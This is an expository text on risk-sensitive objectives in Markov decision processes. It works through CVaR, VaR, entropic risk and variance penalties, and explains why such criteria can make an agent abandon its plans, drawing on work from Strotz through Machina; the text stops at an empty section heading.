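# Risk-sensitive objectives in sequential decisions and why their plans change over time

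## Returns, policies and measures of risk

A risk-sensitive objective compares plans in a way that accounts for how much their results may vary and, above all, how bad they may be. The standard objective in planning and reinforcement learning uses only the average result. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates the difference with a choice between a certain payment of 50 and a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both pay 50 on average, and most people take the certain payment.

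The average return is a poor guide when one disastrous run outweighs many slightly better ones. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving, the timing of liver transplants and HIV treatment among the fields where researchers have tried other criteria. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of a surgeon's route to an organ, where the shortest path may run too close to an artery.

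An agent that acts in steps faces a difficulty absent from the lottery, because it learns as it goes. A criterion that favours one plan at the outset may favour another once some of the uncertainty is resolved, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

### The decision process and the Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent observes the state $s$ at each step, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The return $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ is the total reward over the run, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return is random because the state transitions are random.

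A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The most general kind is a history-dependent policy, in which the action may depend on every earlier state, action and reward. A stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. With ten states and five actions, there are about $10^{17}$ possible histories over ten steps, and a history-dependent policy can assign a different action to each, while a stationary policy is a list of ten actions, one per state.

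For the average return, the short list is enough. Write $V(s)$ for the best average return obtainable from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

The best value now is the best action's reward plus the discounted average of the best values afterwards. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give mild continuity conditions under which this equation has a unique solution and the maximising actions form a stationary policy that no history-dependent policy can beat. If the run has a fixed length, the agent solves the same recursion backwards from the last step, and the best action may also depend on how many steps remain.

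The equation relies on the tower property of averages, which is that the average of conditional averages equals the overall average. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R\mid S_1]\big]$, where $S_1$ is the state after the first step. This lets the agent replace everything that might happen after $S_1$ with one number, the average return given $S_1$. Averages are also monotone, so raising the number for one later state can never lower the overall average. Together, these properties let the agent find the best continuation from each state without considering what it would do in the others. Hau and colleagues point out that the tower property does not hold for most criteria other than the mean when an agent applies them to the whole return.

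### Scoring a distribution of returns

A risk measure assigns a single number to a distribution of returns. Here, a higher number is better, but much of the literature works with costs or reports risk as a positive quantity, so its signs are reversed. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, requires a risk measure to have two properties. A return that is at least as good as another in every outcome must not score worse, and adding a fixed amount to a return must change its score by exactly that amount.

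The oldest criterion used here does not pass both tests. The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-c\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The variance penalty counts returns above the mean as heavily as returns equally far below it. With $c=0.005$, a free ticket that pays 0 or 1000 with equal chance scores $500-0.005\times 250{,}000=-750$, while having no ticket scores 0, so an agent with this objective would decline the ticket.

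Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return. For a risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst outcomes of interest,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup\{z:\ \mathbb{P}(R<z)\le\alpha\}$$

In words, it is the highest level that the return falls below at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. How far below makes no difference to it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

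$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_z\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)^+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(z-R)^+$ is the shortfall of the return below $z$, or zero if there is none, and a quantile at level $\alpha$ is always an optimal choice of $z$. Textbooks often define CVaR as the mean of the returns below VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions. This definition can fail when a single outcome has positive probability, because the worst fraction $\alpha$ may include only part of that probability. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

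Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a tiny probability of a large enough loss can change CVaR by any amount while hardly changing VaR. Statisticians call this sensitivity a lack of robustness, though Shapiro and Li note that some authors consider it an advantage of CVaR. It is the reason to use CVaR for an agent meant to avoid rare catastrophes.

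Entropic risk weights outcomes exponentially:

$$-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

A larger $\beta$ means more risk aversion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show by series expansion that for small $\beta$ the formula is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates the effect of raising $\beta$ with a small grid problem. The agent walks to one of six targets, each with its own delay and its own pair of equally likely payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that maximises the mean chooses a target that pays 70 or 0. At $\beta=0.5$ the best target pays 40 or 10, and at $\beta=1.5$ it pays 20 for certain.

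Distortion risk measures form a family that contains CVaR. They take a mean of the return in which quantiles are reweighted:

$$\int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

The weights $\phi$ are non-negative and integrate to 1. For a risk-averse agent, they never increase with $u$, so bad quantiles count for more. Setting $\phi$ to $1/\alpha$ up to level $\alpha$ and to zero beyond it gives CVaR. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) describes the same family using a concave function that has slope $\phi$ and inflates the probabilities of bad events.

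Another criterion is expected utility, the average $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$ of a fixed function $u$ of the return. Entropic risk ranks plans exactly as expected utility does when $u(x)=-e^{-\beta x}$.

### Two plans on one tree

Suppose an agent's run ends with a return of 10 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, the agent instead reaches a bad branch, where it chooses between two actions. The safe action gives $-50$ for sure. The gamble gives $-100$ with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore has two possible plans before the run starts. Under the safe plan, the return is 10 or $-50$, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Under the gamble plan, it is 10, 0 or $-100$, with probabilities 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08.

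The first two columns of numbers below show these plans' scores at the start. The last two show the scores of the same actions after the agent has reached the bad branch. The agent has collected nothing by then, so only the probabilities have changed.

| Criterion | Gamble, at start | Safe, at start | Gamble, on arrival | Safe, on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −2 | −40 | −50 |
| Variance | 880 | 576 | 2400 | 0 |
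| Variance penalty, c = 0.005 | −4.4 | −4.88 | −52 | −50 |
| VaR at 0.1 | 0 | −50 | −100 | −50 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | −40 | −50 | −100 | −50 |
| Entropic risk, beta = 0.05 | −50.5 | −21.4 | −81.9 | −50 |

At the start, VaR at 0.1 puts the gamble far ahead only because the loss of 100 has probability 0.08, just under the threshold, and so does not affect the VaR. If the loss were 10,000, the VaR would still be 0, while CVaR at 0.2 would fall to $-4000$.

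CVaR at 0.2 is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, which here is the whole of the bad branch. In that branch, the gamble returns $-100$ with total probability 0.08 and 0 with total probability 0.12, for an average of $-40$. The safe plan always returns $-50$ there, so the gamble ranks higher. Under entropic risk at $\beta=0.05$, the safe plan ranks higher because $e^{-\beta R}$ is about 148 at a return of $-100$ and about 12 at $-50$. At $\beta=0.001$ the gamble ranks higher again, with a score of about $-0.45$ against $-2.29$ for the safe plan. These scores are close to what the mean and variance alone predict.

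### The reversal

An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.2 therefore plans to gamble if it lands in the bad branch. If it does land there, it applies the same measure to the outcomes that are still possible. The gamble loses 100 with probability 0.4, so the worst fifth of its outcomes are all $-100$. The safe action gives $-50$, so the agent drops its plan and takes the safe action.

The agent planned to gamble in this branch and nothing unexpected has happened, but it now refuses because the "worst fifth" refers to different outcomes. At the start, the worst fifth was the entire bad branch, so CVaR was the plain average within it. On arrival, it is the worst fifth of that branch, or the worst 4% of the original runs. The same reversal occurs on this tree at any risk level between 0.16 and 0.8, not just at 0.2.

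The last two columns show the same reversal for VaR at 0.1 and for the variance penalty with $c=0.005$. Under the variance penalty, the gamble has an advantage at the start because it raises the average within the bad branch from $-50$ to $-40$, closer to the good branch's 10, which reduces the spread between branches. An agent already in the bad branch no longer counts that spread, so the advantage disappears. The rankings under the mean and entropic risk do not change.

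The tower property is what fails. On arrival the gamble has a CVaR of $-100$, and the good branch has 10. Taking CVaR at 0.2 of those two numbers, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, gives $-100$, although the CVaR of the whole return is $-40$. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) traces the same trouble in control problems to this inequality. (Nested measures, which apply a risk measure one step at a time from the end backwards, adopt the step-by-step number as their objective.)

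Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, built a tree of the same shape, in which the agent gets 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state where it can take 0 for sure or accept a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and $-2$ with probability 0.1. At a risk level of 0.1, planning to accept the bet scores 0.7 at the start, and planning to decline it scores 0. Once the agent reaches the state where it must choose, accepting scores $-2$ and declining still scores 0. They also simulated a larger case on a grid, with a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, a loss of 2 for leaving on the left and a loss of 15 for falling off the bottom. Moves to the right slip downwards twice as often as moves to the left. At a risk level of 0.18, an agent committed to its first plan heads right from every cell, even along the bottom edge. An agent that recomputes CVaR at every cell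 also starts to the right, but if it slips to a lower row, it turns back to leave on the left.

An agent's preference can reverse even without bad luck, and the agent can sometimes predict this from the start. Iancu and colleagues adapt an example in which an agent loses 100 if two tosses of the same coin differ. The probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent scores each option by its expected value under the less favourable of the two. Before the first toss, the chance that the tosses differ is 0.48 in either case, so the bet scores $-48$ and the agent prefers it to a certain loss of 50. After the first toss, whichever side comes up, the less favourable chance that the second toss differs is 0.6, so the bet scores $-60$ and the agent prefers the certain loss.

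Authors call an objective time-consistent when this cannot happen, and *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) gives two versions of the definition. The first requires that a policy that is best over the whole period also be best over every later part of it. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) presents a definition of this kind as a formal statement of Bellman's principle of optimality. The second requires that if one return scores at least as well as another in every state tomorrow, it also scores at least as well today. CVaR also breaks this second rule in the tree. The two plans are equal on the good branch and the safe action scores higher on the bad branch, yet the gamble plan scores higher at the start.

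Shapiro and Li stress that both versions depend on the measure the agent will use later. If the agent in the tree switched from a risk level of 0.2 to a risk level of 1 when it reached the bad branch, it would then compare plain averages and gamble as planned. Gagne and Dayan adjust the risk level in this way to hold an agent to its first plan. Keeping the level fixed is still the natural reading of "the same criterion". According to Iancu and colleagues, it is also common practice in finance, where risk managers typically recompute one measure, such as a ten-day VaR at the 1% level, at every date.

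### History dependence and time inconsistency

Risk-sensitive objectives can depart from the Bellman equation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Many of them lead to history dependence, meaning that the best action depends on reward already collected, so a policy that sees only the current state does worse than one with a record of the past. The change of plan in the tree is an example of time inconsistency, in which the agent departs from its own plan even though it has a complete record.

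Expected utility of the total return produces only history dependence. Suppose an agent counts a positive total at face value and a negative total three times over. Its first step pays 40 or 0 with equal chance and leads to the same state either way. The agent can then stop or accept a bet that adds 50 or subtracts 30 with equal chance. If it has 40, the bet leads to 90 or 10, for an expected utility of 50, against 40 for stopping. If it has 0, the bet leads to 50 or $-30$, for an expected utility of $-20$, against 0 for stopping. The agent should therefore bet only after winning 40, which gives an expected utility of 25 at the start. A stationary policy must follow the same rule in both cases because the state is the same, and the best such policy has an expected utility of 20.

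Yet this agent never revises its plan. Expected utility is an average, so the tower property applies, and a plan that is best overall must be best on every branch that the agent can reach. The agent only needs to track a running total, $x$, alongside the state. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show this with a short calculation, given here for rewards. If the agent receives $u(x+r)-u(x)$ at each step instead of $r$, the intermediate terms cancel over a run and leave $u(R)-u(0)$. The enlarged problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with the usual Bellman equation. If rewards are discounted, the agent must also track the accumulated discount, and *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) credits Bäuerle and Rieder with the proof that it needs no other part of the history.

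Later decisions must take the running total into account because the objective still covers the whole run. Moghimi and colleagues call this total the agent's "stock" and base their algorithms on it. An agent that applied $u$ only to future rewards would stop even after winning 40, but it would be pursuing a different objective.

In the tree with the bad branch, by contrast, the best plan for CVaR at the start is a stationary policy, because the agent can reach the bad branch in only one way and has collected no reward when it gets there. The agent would gain nothing from a record of the past, but it still changes its plan.

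Neither time inconsistency nor the need for history-dependent policies implies the other, though accounts sometimes derive one from the other. The 2023 thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* attributes the need for such policies to time inconsistency, but expected utility is a counterexample because it needs them and is time-consistent. Godbout and Durand list the two as separate difficulties of CVaR, which can have both.

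Once $z$ is fixed in the formula for CVaR, the rest is the expected utility of the return, with the shortfall below $z$ as a penalty. Chávez and Li's result therefore covers CVaR too, so a plan that is best at the start needs only the running total from the history. On the tree, $z=0$ is a best choice for both plans. An agent that keeps $z=0$ in the bad branch compares an expected shortfall of 40 for the gamble with 50 for the safe action, and gambles as planned. An agent that recomputes CVaR in that branch also chooses $z$ again. The best value for the gamble is now $-100$, and the resulting CVaR leads the agent to refuse the gamble.

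With undiscounted rewards, the best choice under exponential utility does not depend on the total reward collected so far. That total, $x$, multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same factor $e^{-\beta x}$, so it cannot change their order.

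## Exponential utility and the problem of changing plans, 1952 to 1990

Economists studied agents that abandon their own plans before control theorists gave agents risk-sensitive objectives. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes a consumer who faces no risk. The consumer spreads a fixed stock of goods over time to maximise a weighted sum of the utility of consumption at each date. The weight on each date depends on how far away the date is, so it changes as the date approaches.

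Suppose the consumer gives weight 1 to today, 0.6 to next year and 0.54 to the year after. Given a choice between 10 next year and 12 the year after, it compares 6 with 6.48 and plans to wait. A year later it compares 10 with $0.6\times12=7.2$ and takes the 10, even though its tastes and information are what it expected them to be.

Strotz proved that such a consumer keeps to its plans only if the weights shrink at a constant rate, which he called the "harmony case". The relative importance of any two dates then stays the same as they approach. The weights $\gamma^t$ in a Markov decision process also shrink at a constant rate, so discounting alone does not make an agent that maximises the average return change its plans.

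### Committed, naive and sophisticated agents

For consumers outside the harmony case, Strotz described three ways of behaving. A naive agent, which Strotz called a spendthrift, picks the plan that looks best today and doesn't foresee that it will choose again tomorrow. A committed agent binds itself to its first plan, or penalizes departures heavily enough to rule them out. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will follow, a strategy Strotz called consistent planning.

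The tree from the previous section distinguishes the three once the agent also has a decision to make at the start. In that tree, the run ended at 10 unless it reached a bad branch, where the agent chose between a certain $-50$ and a gamble on $-100$ or 0. Now the agent can also choose at the start to take a detour, which replaces the bad branch with a certain $-45$, and it maximises CVaR at 0.2.

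| Agent | First choice | Action in the bad branch | CVaR at 0.2 of the actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Tree | Gamble | −40 |
| Naive | Tree | Safe | −50 |
| Sophisticated | Detour | None to take | −45 |

The naive agent turns down the detour because it expects to gamble, but then does not. It ends up with 10 or $-50$ when it could have had 10 or $-45$ with the same probabilities. The sophisticated agent avoids this loss but still does worse than the committed agent, and it would pay up to 5 for a way to bind itself.

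Strotz argued that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often, because they will accept some loss to keep their options open. In the tree, commitment seems to have no downside only because the agent's model of the future is exactly right.

### The exponential recursion

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, found an objective that is sensitive to risk and still permits step-by-step planning. They used the certainty equivalent, the sure amount an agent would accept in place of an uncertain return. They assumed that adding the same amount to every prize in a lottery adds that amount to its certainty equivalent (*[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024)).

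If adding $\Delta$ never changes how the agent ranks lotteries, then $u(v+\Delta)$ must equal $a\,u(v)+b$, where $a>0$ and $b$ depend only on $\Delta$. Dividing the second derivative of this equation with respect to $v$ by the first cancels $a$ and shows that $u''/u'$ has the same value at $v+\Delta$ as at $v$. This ratio is therefore constant, so $u$ is either linear or exponential. For a risk-averse agent, $u(v)=-e^{-\beta v}$, where $\beta$ is the constant $-u''/u'$, the standard measure of risk aversion in economics.

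To derive the recursion, suppose that the agent has already collected $x$, is in state $s$ and has $n$ steps left. It takes action $a$, collects $r(s,a)$ and goes on to earn a random $R'$ over the remaining steps. Maximising expected utility means minimising the average of $e^{-\beta(x+r+R')}$, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta(x+r+R')}\big]=e^{-\beta x}\,e^{-\beta r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R'}\mid s'\big]$$

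As before, the factor $e^{-\beta x}$ does not affect the choice. Write $W_n(s)$ for the smallest average of $e^{-\beta R}$ obtainable over $n$ steps from $s$, with $W_0=1$. Since the sum puts non-negative weight on each later state, the agent does best by minimising separately from each of them:

$$W_n(s)=\min_a\Big\{e^{-\beta r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{n-1}(s')\Big\}$$

Setting $V_n=-\frac1\beta\log W_n$ turns this back into units of reward:

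$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta V_{n-1}(s')}\Big\}$$

This is the Bellman equation with the average over next states replaced by the entropic risk. In the tree at $\beta=0.05$, the bad branch is worth $-50$, the better of $-81.9$ and $-50$. Taking the entropic risk of $-50$ and 10 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 gives $-21.4$, the same value as computing the safe plan's entropic risk from the whole distribution. The same two-stage calculation gave the wrong answer for CVaR.

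For runs without end, Howard and Matheson maximised the certainty equivalent gained per step. Under a fixed policy, each extra step multiplies the vector of average exponentials by a matrix $Q$ with entries $e^{-\beta r(s)}P(s'\mid s)$. Over many steps the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $Q$ dominates, and the gain per step is $g=-\frac1\beta\log\lambda$. Their policy iteration alternates between two calculations. It evaluates the current policy by solving

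$$e^{-\beta(g+v_s)}=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,e^{-\beta(r(s)+v_{s'})}$$

for $g$ and the relative values $v_s$, with one of them fixed at zero. It then improves the policy by choosing in each state the action with the highest certainty equivalent under those values.

The eigenvalue reflects the risk of long spells of low reward, which the average reward per step does not. Suppose a process has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0, and it stays in its current state with probability $p$ and switches otherwise. The average reward per step is 0.5 for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. At $\beta=1$, the gain is 0.38 when $p=0.5$ but only 0.10 when $p=0.9$, because long spells in the zero-reward state become more likely.

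Howard and Matheson assumed that under every stationary policy the process can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that without the first condition, the best gain may depend on the starting state. For most models with larger state spaces, the known proofs also require $\beta$ to be small.

### What beta means

When the return has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-\beta R}$ is $e^{-\beta m+\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. The entropic risk is then exactly

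$$m-\frac{\beta}{2}\sigma^2$$

Markowitz proposed this trade-off between mean and variance for portfolios in 1952. Some papers omit the factor 2 or move it. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, put half the risk parameter in the exponent, so the variance is multiplied by a quarter of that parameter. Values of $\beta$ from different papers can be compared only after checking each paper's convention.

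The formula is only an approximation when the distribution is not normal, and it can be a poor one for rare large losses. For the gamble plan in the tree at $\beta=0.05$, the formula gives a score of $-22$ from the mean and variance, but the true score is $-50.5$. Smith and Chapman argue that when the conditions for the approximation do not hold, the objective is an infinite combination of moments, which makes it hard to interpret and makes $\beta$ hard to set.

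$\beta$ also has an interpretation that holds for any distribution of returns. Suppose an adversary changes the probabilities to minimize the average return plus a penalty, which is $1/\beta$ times the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the true ones. Entropic risk equals this minimum. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty for a given distortion small. In the safe plan at $\beta=0.05$, the adversary would raise the probability of the bad branch from 0.2 to 0.83, and a designer can at least ask whether a distortion of that size is plausible.

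The choice of $\beta$ matters because a small increase can take the entropic risk from a finite value to minus infinity. For example, a task might give a reward of $-1$ per step and end at each step with probability 0.1, so it takes ten steps on average. Its entropic risk is $-13.4$ at $\beta=0.05$ and $-30.3$ at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.11$ it is minus infinity, because each further step multiplies the probability that the task is still running by 0.9 and the exponential penalty by $e^{0.11}\approx1.116$, and the product of these factors exceeds 1. A task that ends with probability 0.05 per step takes twice as long on average but also scores minus infinity at this $\beta$, so the agent cannot tell the two apart by their scores.

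Exponential utility also ignores wealth. Because the factor $e^{-\beta x}$ drops out of the recursion, the agent takes no bigger risks when it is richer. An agent with $\beta=0.05$ refuses an even chance of losing 14 whether it has 20 or 20 million, and however large the other prize is. The loss alone contributes $\tfrac12 e^{0.7}\approx1.007$ to the average exponential, while declining contributes only 1. This behavior is hardly credible for a person. If a machine's losses do equal harm at any level of past success, its designer may want the indifference to wealth, but would also have to accept that the machine refuses unlimited gains.

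### Discounting and the fading of risk aversion

Chung and Sobel (1987) combined exponential utility with discounted rewards. According to Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand (1997), they and others obtained an optimality equation and a method of value iteration for finite state spaces. Discounting changes the recursion because the return is now $r_0+\gamma R'$, where $R'$ is the return measured from the next step:

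$$e^{-\beta(r_0+\gamma R')}=e^{-\beta r_0}\,e^{-(\beta\gamma)R'}$$

The exponential still factorises, but the risk aversion applied to $R'$ is $\beta\gamma$ instead of $\beta$. After $k$ steps it is $\beta\gamma^k$. The value of a state therefore depends on the current risk aversion as well:

$$V(s,\beta)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta\gamma V(s',\beta\gamma)}\Big\}$$

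The best action in a given state can change merely because time has passed. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example from Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Every second step, an agent chooses between a bold lottery that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance and a cautious one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The agent's effective risk aversion starts at $\beta = 1$ and is multiplied by the discount factor of 0.5 at each step, so it has fallen to 0.25 by the second choice. The cautious lottery is better only while effective risk aversion exceeds about 0.456, so the best plan is to choose the cautious lottery the first time and the bold one every time after that.

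That plan has an entropic risk of 1.64, against 1.53 for always being cautious and 1.21 for always being bold. No stationary policy is optimal. An agent that restarts its calculation with $\beta=1$ at every choice will be cautious every time, although each time it plans to be bold from the next choice on. An agent that lets its risk aversion fade as the equation prescribes keeps to its plan, because it keeps maximising the utility of the original discounted total.

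In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal plan always follows a single stationary policy after a fixed number of steps. Jaquette had already stated the result, but they found several steps of his proof hard to verify. They first show that one stationary policy is optimal for all sufficiently small $\beta$. This holds because there are finitely many pairs of stationary policies to compare, and the difference in score between any two is a smooth enough function of $\beta$ that it cannot keep changing sign as $\beta$ approaches zero. Since $\beta\gamma^k$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, it eventually becomes small enough for that policy to be optimal. With infinitely many states, the result can fail.

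The agent can change its plan without learning anything new. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, compares a bill of 1,000 due in one year with probability 0.3 and a bill of 2,000 due in two years with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.92 a year and $\beta=0.001$. Today the later bill scores about $-367$ and the earlier one $-373$, so the agent prefers the later bill. Just before the first year is up, with nothing learned about either bill, the later one scores about $-425$ and the earlier one $-415$, so the preference has reversed. Strotz's constant discount rate no longer guarantees consistent plans, because his result applies to a sum of separate utilities for each date, and here the utility function applies to the total.

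Applying the utility function to each date's reward would make plans consistent over time again, but the agent would then ignore the risk that losses accumulate. Osogami's example is a choice between paying 1,000 today and a 4.75% chance of having to pay 1,000 on each of twenty consecutive days. A cautious person might pay today to rule out a bill of 20,000. An agent that adds up daily disutilities never pays today, whatever the shape of its utility function, because if a payment of 1,000 has disutility $d$, the risky option has an expected disutility of at most $20\times0.0475\,d=0.95\,d$.

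### Preferences about when uncertainty resolves

In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) offered a way for an agent to be consistent over time and still averse to risk in future prospects. In their theory, the agent chooses among lotteries that specify when each uncertainty resolves as well as what the agent receives. They kept consistency over time as an axiom and gave up the assumption that only the final probabilities matter. In the resulting formula, today's value is a function of today's payoff and the average of tomorrow's value. If the function is convex in that average, the agent prefers to learn outcomes early, and if it is concave, the agent prefers to learn them late. If it is linear, the agent is indifferent to the timing, and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

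One member of the family replaces the average in the discounted Bellman equation with entropic risk and keeps $\beta$ the same at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\tfrac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta V(s')}\Big\}$$

In Jaquette's example, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz find that the best policy under this objective is to take the cautious lottery every time. This policy is stationary, and the agent never departs from it.

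The drawback is that the value of a prospect now depends on when the agent learns the outcome, even if it can do nothing with the information. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 100 or nothing two steps from now, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$. If the agent sees the coin only at the end, the prospect is worth 11.1. If it sees the coin one step earlier, the prospect is worth 12.3, because the agent then discounts the prize before assessing the risk and so faces a smaller gamble. It would therefore give up about 1.2 to see the coin earlier. People may have such preferences, since waiting for a result can be unpleasant, but in a machine's objective they are more likely a side effect of the formula than something its designer intended.

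### Hammond's argument for independence

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Hammond (1988) used decision trees to argue for the independence axiom, the assumption that separates expected utility from most other criteria. The axiom requires an agent that prefers lottery $P$ to lottery $Q$ to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery $S$. Allais had shown in the early 1950s that many people violate it. CVaR violates it in the tree, because it ranks the safe action above the gamble when the two are compared on their own, but below the gamble when each is mixed with an 80% chance of 10.

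The argument compares two trees. In the first, chance moves first and gives the agent $S$ with probability $1-p$; otherwise the agent chooses between $P$ and $Q$. In the second, the agent chooses at the start between two mixtures, one giving $P$ with probability $p$ and the other giving $Q$ with probability $p$, with both giving $S$ otherwise. Hammond assumed that an agent inside a tree acts as it would if the remaining part were the whole problem, so an agent that prefers $P$ to $Q$ takes $P$ if it reaches the choice in the first tree. He also assumed that the agent selects the same distribution of final outcomes in any two trees that offer the same distributions. The agent must therefore choose the mixture containing $P$ in the second tree, as independence requires. Applied to all finite trees, and with a continuity condition added, these assumptions imply expected utility.

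The derivation is sound, but satisfying the independence axiom is not enough to make plans stable. The agent in Jaquette's example that resets $\beta$ to 1 at each choice satisfies the axiom every time and still abandons its plans. To keep to them, it would also have to apply the same utility function to the same definition of the final outcome at every choice.

The argument also does not count against an agent that openly rejects its assumptions. A sophisticated CVaR agent treats the two trees differently, gambling if it can choose at the start and playing safe if it must choose in the bad branch. This leaves it worse off, since it would give up some reward to avoid having the later choice, but it foresees the loss and plans for it. The naive agent does worse, as its refusal of the detour showed, because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour. The example is therefore evidence against naive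 planning, not against CVaR as such.

### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, rejected the assumption that an agent partway through a decision tree must treat the rest of the tree as a fresh problem. He argued that if an agent's preferences about one branch depend on what might have happened on another, they can still do so after the agent learns which branch occurred. A risk the agent has borne can therefore remain relevant to its later choices even if the bad outcome did not occur.

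He gives the example of a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son argues that his mother should toss again, since she still prefers a toss to simply giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. She does not seem inconsistent, but an agent with the same preferences that forgot each toss would keep tossing forever.

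In Machina's account, an agent that reaches a branch of probability $p$ still compares $pP+(1-p)S$ with $pQ+(1-p)S$, where $S$ is what the other branches offered. The CVaR agent in the bad branch therefore still compares $-40$ with $-50$, and gambles. It acts like Strotz's committed agent, but willingly, so it needs no device to bind it. It has to remember only the threshold $z=0$ from the previous section and a running total, not the whole tree.

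A defender of Hammond can answer that the mother's outcomes are badly described, and that she maximises expected utility if "no treat after a fair toss" and "no treat without one" count as different outcomes. But if an agent can include its whole history in the outcome, it can justify almost any behaviour, and the independence axiom rules out very little.

The difficulty for Machina is deciding which past risks count. Suppose that before entering the tree, the agent faced a 50% chance of losing 200 in an accident, which did not happen. If the run began before that danger, accidents make up the worst fifth of all outcomes. CVaR at 0.2 is then $-200$ whatever the agent does now, so it is indifferent among the gamble, the safe action and a certain loss of 150. If the run began after the danger, the agent prefers to gamble, and if it began in the bad branch, the agent prefers to play safe. The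 future is identical in all three cases. A planning problem with a stated starting point settles this by convention, but the agent's conduct in an emergency then depends on where someone chose to start the run.

An expected-utility maximiser's choices do not depend on unrealised branches, but in general the agent must still know what rewards it has already collected. Only those with linear or exponential utility can always ignore past rewards as well. If rewards are discounted, an agent with exponential utility must still track how many steps have passed, because discounting makes its effective risk aversion fall over time. A later theorem on time-consistent risk measures also singles out entropic risk, using a different argument.

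## Variance penalties in Markov decision processes, from 1982

The variance penalty began as a rule for a single decision. In the portfolio model that Markowitz published in 1952, an investor divides money among securities once and then waits. If $w$ lists the amounts held, $m$ the expected gain per unit and $\Sigma$ the covariances of the gains, the investor maximises

$$w^\top m-c\,w^\top\Sigma w$$

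This objective needs only means and covariances as inputs, and it is easy to maximize because it is a quadratic with a single peak. For one risky security that beats the riskless rate by $\mu$ on average, with variance $\sigma^2$, the best amount to hold is $\mu/(2c\sigma^2)$. An investor who makes only one decision cannot later depart from the plan, but one who can rebalance along the way may want to. More generally, the same problem can arise when an agent in an MDP applies the penalty to the return of a whole run.

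### Computing the variance of a return

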